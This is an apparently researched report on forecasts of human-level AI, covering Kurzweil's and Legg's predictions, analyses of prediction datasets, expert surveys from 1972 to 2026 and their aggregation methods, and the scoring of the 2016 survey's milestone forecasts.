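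Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has three years left and may turn out to be right, though he was largely wrong about the method. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but the language models that made the forecast look plausible learned mainly from text.

### Legg's distribution

Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had been predicting "roughly human level AGI [artificial general intelligence] in the year 2025" for a decade before he made a more precise forecast in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The average was later because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

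Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, thought the range was too narrow. He argued that other people with similar knowledge would not agree on such a window, so Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample was quite likely biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both fields who disagreed strongly.

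Legg gave a wider range in a 2011 interview. Asked for the years by which human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, he said 2018, 2028 and 2050. His 80% range was therefore 32 years wide, compared with 18 years for the 90% range in the blog post.

At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards later years, again with a most likely year of 2025 and an average of 2028. Those two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. Counting from the start of 2012, the most likely time is 13 years away and the average is 16. In a log-normal distribution with spread σ,

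average ÷ most likely value = e^(1.5σ²)

so σ is about 0.37, and the median is 13 × e^(σ²), or about 15 years. About half of the probability therefore lay before the end of 2026. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, the same curve leaves roughly a 25% chance that it will come in 2027 or 2028.

Legg now gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. This looks like the answer he gave in 2011, but it is more optimistic, because his old forecast would imply a lower chance now that years have passed without AGI. Either he has seen evidence of faster progress or he is now forecasting something easier. He defines minimal AGI as able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would also be capable of exceptional achievements such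 as developing new scientific theories. His 2009 post had no such definitions, although he predicted in it that sceptics would deny that AGI had arrived when it did.

He also made shorter-term forecasts that can already be checked. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, and Frontier did so in 2022. In 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, but it did not process sound. Both forecasts were a little over two years early, a small error for predictions made eight to ten years ahead.

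| Forecaster | Form of the forecast | Event | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, in any of four ways | Early end held; four years left |
| Kurzweil | By 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Three years left |
| Legg, 2009 | Most likely 2025; 90% chance between 2018 and 2036 | "Roughly human level" AGI | Most likely year has passed; ten years left |

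### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala studied such statements as a group, using a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, had commissioned the collection. Of the 257 predictions, 95 included a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 forecasts into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and rounded it down, so Vinge's interval of 2005 to 2030 became 2017. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. If a forecaster gave a date only for AI above or below human level, such as superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they can describe either a range or a deadline.

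The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. A popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too far off to be proved wrong during their career. The conversion rules may have created some of the cluster, since "some time in the next forty years" could have been recorded as twenty years away.

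The data did not fit another popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them from before the late 1980s. The people who made them had placed human-level AI about as far in the future as other forecasters did. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. They may be right, but similar time horizons are weak evidence, because someone who always predicts AI in twenty years will eventually be correct. A forecast from 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away also doesn't come due until 2026 to 2035.

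They had expected poor forecasts because people develop good judgement when they get quick feedback, and AI forecasters get almost none. They also distinguished work that takes only effort and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs new ideas, which is unpredictable. One of their examples of the latter was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. They noted that forecasters who derived a date for AI from Moore's law were assuming, often without argument, that AI needed no new insights.

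### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated this claim. But in 2016 Grace reported on the AI Impacts blog that the claim came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The public data had no column showing who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had reached a prediction, and one of these, headed "expert authority", marked 62 entries, exactly the number of expert predictions in the paper. The label seems to have meant that a prediction relied on the unexplained judgement of an expert, either the forecaster or someone the forecaster had consulted. AI researchers who backed their dates with a model or an argument therefore counted as non-experts, while the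 journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups because they had relied on unexplained judgement for one prediction but not for another.

The comparison therefore showed nothing about whether experts forecast differently from other people. Armstrong then replotted the data, sorting the forecasters by occupation.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
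|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some contain very few people. Armstrong thought every group except the "others" still showed a clear preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The preference looks weak among AI researchers outside the AGI field, because nearly as many of them chose dates more than 75 years away.

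### Sixty-five predictions and the people who made them

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results, entries that were not about general AI, and predictions that one person had repeated within ten years from the collection. It added some missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists up to two dates for each statement. The forecaster implied that AI was still less likely than not until at least the first date, and more likely than not by the second. "Not by 2080" gives only the first kind of date, while "in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. The medians were 2033 for "less likely than not" and 2037 for "more likely than not".

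People who wrote before 2000 looked about as far ahead as people who wrote later. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until AI was only 0.13, though this is less striking because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. Six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All six gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

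Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg each kept the same predicted date for human-level AI for a decade or more. If they had always predicted it was the same number of years away, their dates would have moved a year later every year.

Forecasters' age had almost no correlation (−0.017) with their predicted wait for human-level AI, whereas the Maes-Garreau law implies that older people should predict shorter waits.

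AI Impacts then compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In four cases it could compare medians directly. The survey median was later than the statement median by 23, 11 and 7 years in three cases and earlier by 2 years in the fourth, which averages to about ten years later. Three other surveys gave results within the range that the statements suggested. The groups were only roughly matched, and one set of interviews counted as both statements and surveys.

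The likely reason is that people with something exciting to say are more likely to make public statements. Suppose that 30 researchers out of 100 expect human-level AI in 20 years, 40 expect it in 40 years, and 30 expect it in 80 years. A survey of all 100 would find a median of 40 years. But if half of the most optimistic group, a fifth of the middle group and a tenth of the most pessimistic group speak publicly, they make 15, 8 and 3 statements, with a median of 20 years. Anyone relying on those statements would think researchers expect AI twice as soon as they do, even if everyone who spoke was honest.

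The real gap may be larger than ten years. A person who thinks AI is likely by 2020 but is asked only about 2060 will say yes, and their forecast is then recorded as 2060.

Among predictions in the collection made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know something that the others don't, but the gap may also reflect selection, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it.

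### How Kurzweil's other predictions turned out

Kurzweil, unusually, published a long list of dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes how he expected the world to be in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers, one of whom judged all 172, to assess them in random order. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. In 2020 Armstrong did the same for the 2019 predictions, with more volunteers.

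| | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 105 |
| Volunteers | 9 | 34 |
| Judgements | 531 | 3,078 |
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

The share of judgements that rated Kurzweil's predictions at least weakly true fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for those twenty years ahead. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, also reports that another group of volunteers judged the 2009 predictions more harshly, at 30% true and 57% false, though they did not assess them in random order. A later, stricter check of Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions found 7% accurate.

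Kurzweil scored himself far higher. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86% were entirely or essentially correct. An earlier count, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, put 102 of 108 predictions in those two categories, or 94%.

Some of the difference comes from the dates. Kurzweil said his predictions were for decades rather than single years, so he counted some that were a few years late as essentially correct. He also interpreted his wording generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves.

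Scores also depend on how assessors divide up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so the forecast earned half marks despite being wrong about the new technology.

Armstrong and colleagues found 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggested that he did not learn much from his mistakes. It is hard to judge the 42% without knowing how other forecasters in 1999 would have done on the same topics.

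Kurzweil also gave no probabilities. If we treat each prediction as a 100% forecast and leave out the undecided judgements, his Brier score is the share judged false or weakly false. That share was 0.52 for 2009 and 0.73 for 2019, both worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every prediction a 50% chance.

The volunteers who assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were unanimous on only five, and they judged all five false. His predictions about virtual reality were especially weak. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true a few months late because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Kurzweil seems to have done better on software, which is mostly what his Turing test forecast for 2029 is about. A comment under *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that his forecasts of speech recognition, live captions and everyday machine translation had come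 true by about 2020, but that he had expected too much change in hardware and biology.

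## Expert surveys of long-range dates, 1972 to 2026

Expert surveys have given dates about ten years later than public statements, probably because they also reach researchers who would never publish a forecast. Since 2009, surveys have usually asked each respondent for a percentile forecast (the 10%, 50% and 90% years) instead of a single date.

### From one date to three

Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists took part in a 1972 poll on when a computer would show "intelligence at adult human level". The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results, but it is unclear whether he ran the poll, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Respondents chose between 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the answers as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. These add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.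 If so, 18 people chose 20 years or less, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose more than 50. The median choice was 50 years, or 2022.

Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is a longer wait than the 30 to 40 years in almost all later surveys. It counts against the idea that early AI researchers were always wildly optimistic. But the options were coarse, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. The answers also don't show how sure people were, so an answer of 50 years could be a confident estimate or little more than a guess.

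The organisers of AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, used the same format. They asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose "never". The audience also voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. On that question, 14% said never and 46% expected it within 50 years, while only 19% expected the machines themselves by then. The second question was about knowing how to build a machine rather than building one, and "every other aspect of human intelligence" may sound broader than "human thought", but the wording probably accounts for some of the difference.

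Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, asked 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, for all three percentiles. The median answers for passing a Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. The 50% year was 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) adds that the dates moved by only a few years when participants assumed an extra $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion, because of a typo on some forms).

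*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports on 35 forms collected at a conference in Oxford in January 2011. Answers for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2030 to 3050, with the middle half between 2040 and 2080. Two people thought human-level AI was impossible.

Müller and Bostrom then surveyed four larger groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid words that respondents already associated with a particular camp. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey that kept the term but defined it much more strictly. This report uses HLMI in that stricter sense. The survey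 was sent to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences.

| Survey | Sample | Response rate | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Unknown | A computer with intelligence at adult human level | Not asked | 2022 (median choice) | Not asked |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference participants | Unknown | Machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | Not asked | After 2056 (median choice) | Not asked |
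| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | Unknown | A machine passes a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 conference participants | About 41% | A machine can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | 170 people in four groups | 31% | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
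| Grace and colleagues, 2016, median answers | 352 machine learning researchers | 21% | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |
| The same survey, averaged curves | As above | As above | As above | 2025 | 2061 | Not reported |

The 72 people from the AGI conferences strongly influenced Müller and Bostrom's combined median of 2040, because they made up 42% of the sample and their own median was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists 2040 for the most-cited authors, but that is the median for all four groups combined.

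The form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers could pull the mean far beyond the median. The mean for a 50% chance was 2081, and changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 would have added another 18 years. Medians avoid this problem, but they can still omit some respondents. For the 90% question, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers from the mean. If they also excluded them from the median, the reported median of 2075 is too early for the whole sample. Counting those 28 answers as later than any date would move the median to roughly the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

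Some respondents also seem to have contradicted themselves. About 30 ticked the option that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, yet only seven answered "never" when asked by what year there was a 50% chance of one existing. Unless the others skipped that question, more than 20 people named a year for a machine they had said no method would help to build.

Sceptics may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and refused to fill it in. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. These gave no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but three responses are too few to show much.

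### Averaging the curves

Grace and colleagues combined the answers differently. Each respondent had given three points, such as a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. The researchers fitted a gamma curve to each person's points. The curve rises from zero today towards 100%, and one number sets its shape and another its scale in years. Two numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so they chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between it and the points. For the answers above, a curve with shape 2 and scale 24 years comes close, with 13% at 15 years, 50% at 40 and 92% at 100.

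They then averaged the curves year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, and there are N respondents, then

average chance by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) ÷ N

The aggregate forecast for a 50% chance is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging people's curves can widen the range. Suppose Ann is sure AI will come between 2030 and 2050 and thinks every moment in those years equally likely, while Bob thinks the same about 2070 to 2090. Each has a range of 16 years between the 10% and 90% points. The average curve reaches 10% in 2034, when Ann's curve reaches 20%, and 90% in 2086, when Bob's reaches 80%, so its range is 52 years.

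| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2032 | 2040 | 2048 | 16 |
| Bob | 2072 | 2080 | 2088 | 16 |
| Average of their two curves | 2034 | 2050 to 2070 | 2086 | 52 |
| Median of their answers | 2052 | 2060 | 2068 | 16 |
| Two people who agree but are very unsure | 2034 | 2060 | 2086 | 52 |

The average range is more than three times as wide as either person's, and the average curve is flat at 50% from 2050 to 2070 because both Ann and Bob are certain that AI won't arrive in those years. The last row describes two people who each spread their probability evenly from mid-2027 to mid-2092. Their average has the same 10% and 90% years as Ann and Bob's, so someone who sees only the aggregate range can't tell whether the forecasters are confident but disagree or are all unsure.

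The widening follows from a general formula:

variance of the average curve = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Ann's and Bob's forecasts each have a variance of 33 (in years squared). Their means, 2040 and 2080, are each 20 years from the midpoint, which adds 400 to the variance of the combined forecast. Disagreement between Ann and Bob therefore accounts for 92% of the total variance of 433.

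Taking the median of each answer separately, as Müller and Bostrom did, has the opposite drawback. In this example, it completely hides the disagreement by giving a narrow range in the 2050s and 2060s that neither person believes.

The 2016 results show the same widening. The averaged curve reached 10% after nine years, in 2025. But AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 15 years when asked for a year, and only a 1% chance within ten years when asked for a probability. A minority of optimists can account for the difference. For example, if a fifth of respondents gave a 40% chance of HLMI by 2025 and everyone else gave 2.5%, the average would be 10%. The averaged curve therefore overstates how likely the typical researcher in 2016 thought HLMI was by 2025.

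Respondents disagreed widely. The averaged curve reached 50% after 30 years for those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and after 74 years for those who had done so in North America. According to AI Impacts, more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher, which suggests that many did not realize how much opinions varied.

Grace and colleagues also drew a 95% confidence band around the average curve. The band shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers. It is much narrower than the range of dates that respondents considered possible, and it shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much.

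### The effect of the wording

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two ways of asking about dates. Half gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. A person with a settled view should give answers that lie on the same curve either way.

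The researchers asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. Full automation would arrive when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers.

| Question in 2016 | HLMI (every task) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
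| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 3% |

Respondents who gave a year put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years at 50%, while those who gave a probability put it at 30%. The researchers had meant to ask for the probability within 50 years, but a typo changed this to 40, which made the direct comparison possible. The two groups were closer on the near future, with one expecting a 10% chance after 15 years and the other after 20. People who gave probabilities also implied later dates in the questions on individual jobs and in most of those on narrower tasks. Grace and colleagues found no clear evidence about which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

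Some accounts of the survey give 2056 and others 2061 because the two dates are calculated differently. The 2056 date adds 40 years to 2016, using the median answer from only the respondents who were asked for years. (AI Impacts gives 2057 in one place.) The 2061 date adds 45 years, taken from the averaged curves for both formats. The 2056 date is the better one to compare with Müller and Bostrom's 2040, because they also asked for years and took medians. The stricter definition presumably explains some of the 16-year difference.

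The difference between tasks and occupations was even larger. On the averaged curves, the chance that machines could do every occupation reached 10% in 2036 and 50% in 2138, 77 years after the 50% date for every task. Some accounts give 2136 because they use the rounded figure of 120 years instead of 122. The two median estimates of the chance within 20 years differed by a factor of a thousand.

Yet jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every job too. On that reasoning, HLMI can't come before the automation of all occupations. The median respondent even expected HLMI ten years before machines could do the single job of AI researcher. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents probably don't explain gaps this large.

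In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the same gap in later surveys but don't know what causes it. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question also followed several others about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about specific jobs, such as surgeon, may find full automation harder to imagine than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

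These gaps make it hard to treat a survey's range as a measure of how uncertain the date is. In 2016 the HLMI curve took 36 years to rise from 10% to 50%, and asking about occupations instead moved the 50% point by more than twice that. A range from either question alone omits this source of error, because it records only respondents' doubts about the question they were asked. Most of them probably had no probability in mind for each year and worked out an answer on the spot, so the wording influenced what they thought of. A range covering both questions would have to run from 2025 to well after 2138. That might reflect the real uncertainty, but it would be too wide to be much use for planning.

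Averaging many people's guesses partly cancels their independent errors, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues mention that averages of noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other fields. But averaging doesn't cancel the effect of a wording that pushes everyone in the same direction. More respondents would have made the estimates of 2061 and 2138 more precise without bringing them closer together.

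### How the dates moved

The researchers repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents (17% of those they contacted) and in October 2023 with 2,778 (15%). They used the same definition of HLMI and the same averaging method, and kept the typo so that the results would be comparable.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
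| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% date for HLMI hardly moved, so the expected wait shrank. The date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 sample covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest, so the change in sample probably explains little of the shift.

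In the 2023 survey, question wording still affected the dates more than the eventful year since the 2022 survey had. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. But the mix of wordings had not changed since 2022, so wording can't explain why the dates moved. Surveys like these may be better at tracking the direction of opinion than at predicting when HLMI will arrive. The direction is less clear for occupations, where the 50% date moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier.

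The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

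According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to read 2050 as the year with a 50% chance, but that leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Allowing for it, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if one draws a straight line between the published points. (This is approximate, because the median chance and the median date may come from different people.)

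The later dates of 2050 and 2057 don't show that experts have become more cautious since the 2023 survey, which gave 2047. The panel includes many people who don't do AI research, and its members must first agree that AGI exists, which could take years. But its definition leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier.

The panel's short-range forecasts from the same weeks look too low. The evaluator METR measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that AI models complete with 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That increase was more than three-quarters of what the median expert had expected for the rest of the year.

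### Which dates have come due

As of December 2026, the 10% years have passed for the AGI-09 survey (2020), Müller and Bostrom's survey (2022) and the averaged curve of 2016 (2025). The events in the last two forecasts had not happened by their 10% years. At the end of 2022 no machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and at the end of 2025 none could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

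We learn very little about forecasters from a single outcome like this. Someone who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.01, and someone who gave it 1% gets 0.0001. The outcome favours the second forecast by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It favours a 10% forecast over even a 40% one by only 1.5 to 1.

Having more respondents doesn't make these surveys a better test of expert forecasting. Müller and Bostrom had 170 and the 2016 survey had 352, but they all forecast much the same event, which either happens by a given year or doesn't. If 500 people gave it a 10% chance, they would all be right or wrong together. The two surveys aren't separate tests either. A machine that could do every task could also do most professions, so if no machine could do most professions by 2025, both forecasts for that year must have had the same outcome. The 32 narrower milestones in the 2016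 survey, many of them with nearer dates, provide a better test.

The 2011 survey did contain one such question, which asked for the chance that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. This is weak evidence for judging a forecast that gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028. No respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, so all of those answers are still open.

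Only the 1972 poll has a median date that has already passed. In that poll, 37 of the 62 answers named a period that had ended by 2022. Whether the 50-year forecasts were badly wrong depends on what counts as intelligence at adult human level. The AI systems of December 2026 might meet that standard if it covers only written work, which would make a 50-year forecast about four years too early. They don't meet it if a machine must be able to learn a new trade and hold down the job as an adult can.

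The other definitions are also ambiguous. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear which version of the Turing test the AGI-09 participants had in mind. An easy version may have been passed before their 10% year, but one as hard as the test in Kurzweil's bet was not. Müller and Bostrom later wrote that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most" professions, since most professions are not necessarily the ones in which most people work. It is also unclear how their definition counts mainly manual jobs. If office work were enough, a judge might rule within a few years that the definition had been met, more than a decade before the median 50% date. The stricter 2016 definition of HLMI would not be met until machines could also do every physical task more cheaply than people.

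The panel's rule for AGI in 2026 avoids some of these arguments because its members settle the question by vote. But the forecast then depends partly on how they will interpret the definition. They may already have had different standards in mind, since a footnote to the published results describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text.

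## How the 2016 survey's milestone forecasts came out

Besides asking about HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers in 2016 when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Many of the predicted dates have now passed. The respondents predicted almost exactly how many of the tasks AI would manage in the first six years, but they were poor at predicting which ones, and they placed two mathematical tasks decades too late. When a mostly new group answered the same questions in 2022, its forecasts were much worse.

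### Scoring the first six years

Each researcher saw four of the tasks, chosen at random, and estimated when each would be feasible, giving either years or probabilities as in the HLMI question. According to AI Impacts, a task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

Nobody can directly observe whether a laboratory could have done a task within the year that the definition allows. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, instead counted a task as met if somebody had publicly shown an AI doing it by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. To account for the laboratory's year, Levermore compared the results with the chances the researchers had given for five and a half years. Under this rule, a task that nobody attempts counts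 as unmet even if it would have been easy.

He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to meet about nine of the milestones by then, and judged that it had met ten. Many of these judgments were debatable, so he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number met.

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore also needed each task's probability at 5.5 years, but the researchers had given only three points. He rounded down to the probability at the last point that had passed. For writing simple Python programs, the median answers were a 10% chance after 3 years and a 50% chance after 10, so he used 10%. He also used 10% for tasks whose 10% date had not yet arrived.

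| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Tasks met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Most of the total comes from the six tasks that AI managed despite a rounded forecast of 10%.

Levermore had first published a score of 0.19, but two days later he reversed two of his verdicts. Changing the computer game StarCraft from met to not met had no effect, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Changing another task, explaining a game-playing program's moves, from not met to met raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, which accounts for the whole increase in the overall score.

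He thought that rounding down was unfair to the researchers because it made them look more cautious than they were. Rounding down does worsen their score on the tasks AI managed, but it improves their score on the tasks AI didn't manage. If we draw straight lines between the stated points instead, the forecast for Python rises from 10% to 24%, and its squared gap falls from 0.81 to 0.57. The forecast for beating the best players at Angry Birds, which no AI had done, rises from 50% to 80%, and its squared gap grows from 0.25 to 0.64. Over all 32 tasks the two effects nearly cancel, and the score comes to 0.22.

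### How good is 0.21?

Levermore compared the score with those of hypothetical panels. Some gave dates that were all earlier or later by the same factor, and one gave the same dates shuffled among the tasks.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
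| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

He concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate about the pace of progress, and to a lesser degree about which areas would progress fastest.

The second conclusion has less support than it appears to from the table. The 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle, which scored worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. A more revealing comparison is with a forecaster who knows how many tasks AI will manage but not which ones. Ten out of 32 is 31%, and giving every task a 31% chance scores 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.21. The researchers did no better than that. Nobody in 2016 could have known that the total would be ten, but the researchers' own total of nine, spread evenly over the tasks, would have scored 0.22, so nearly all of their success came from getting the total about right.

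### Medians, ranges and the history essay

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the median date for each task with the year in which AI first did it. He counted six tasks that came sooner than the median and six that came later, and found no bias either way. Only Angry Birds had fallen outside the researchers' range. (He calls this a 90% range, but it runs from the 10% year to the 90% year, so it should contain about 80% of outcomes.)

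Alexander's count of six late tasks looks too low, since at least seven were late by the dates in his own table. The six early tasks all had a median date of 2026, so in 2023 they could only have been early or still open. Counting early arrivals before the due date creates the bias that Lehmann described. The fairer sample is the nine tasks whose median dates had passed by February 2023. AI had done four of them by then, about what one would expect of 50% forecasts.

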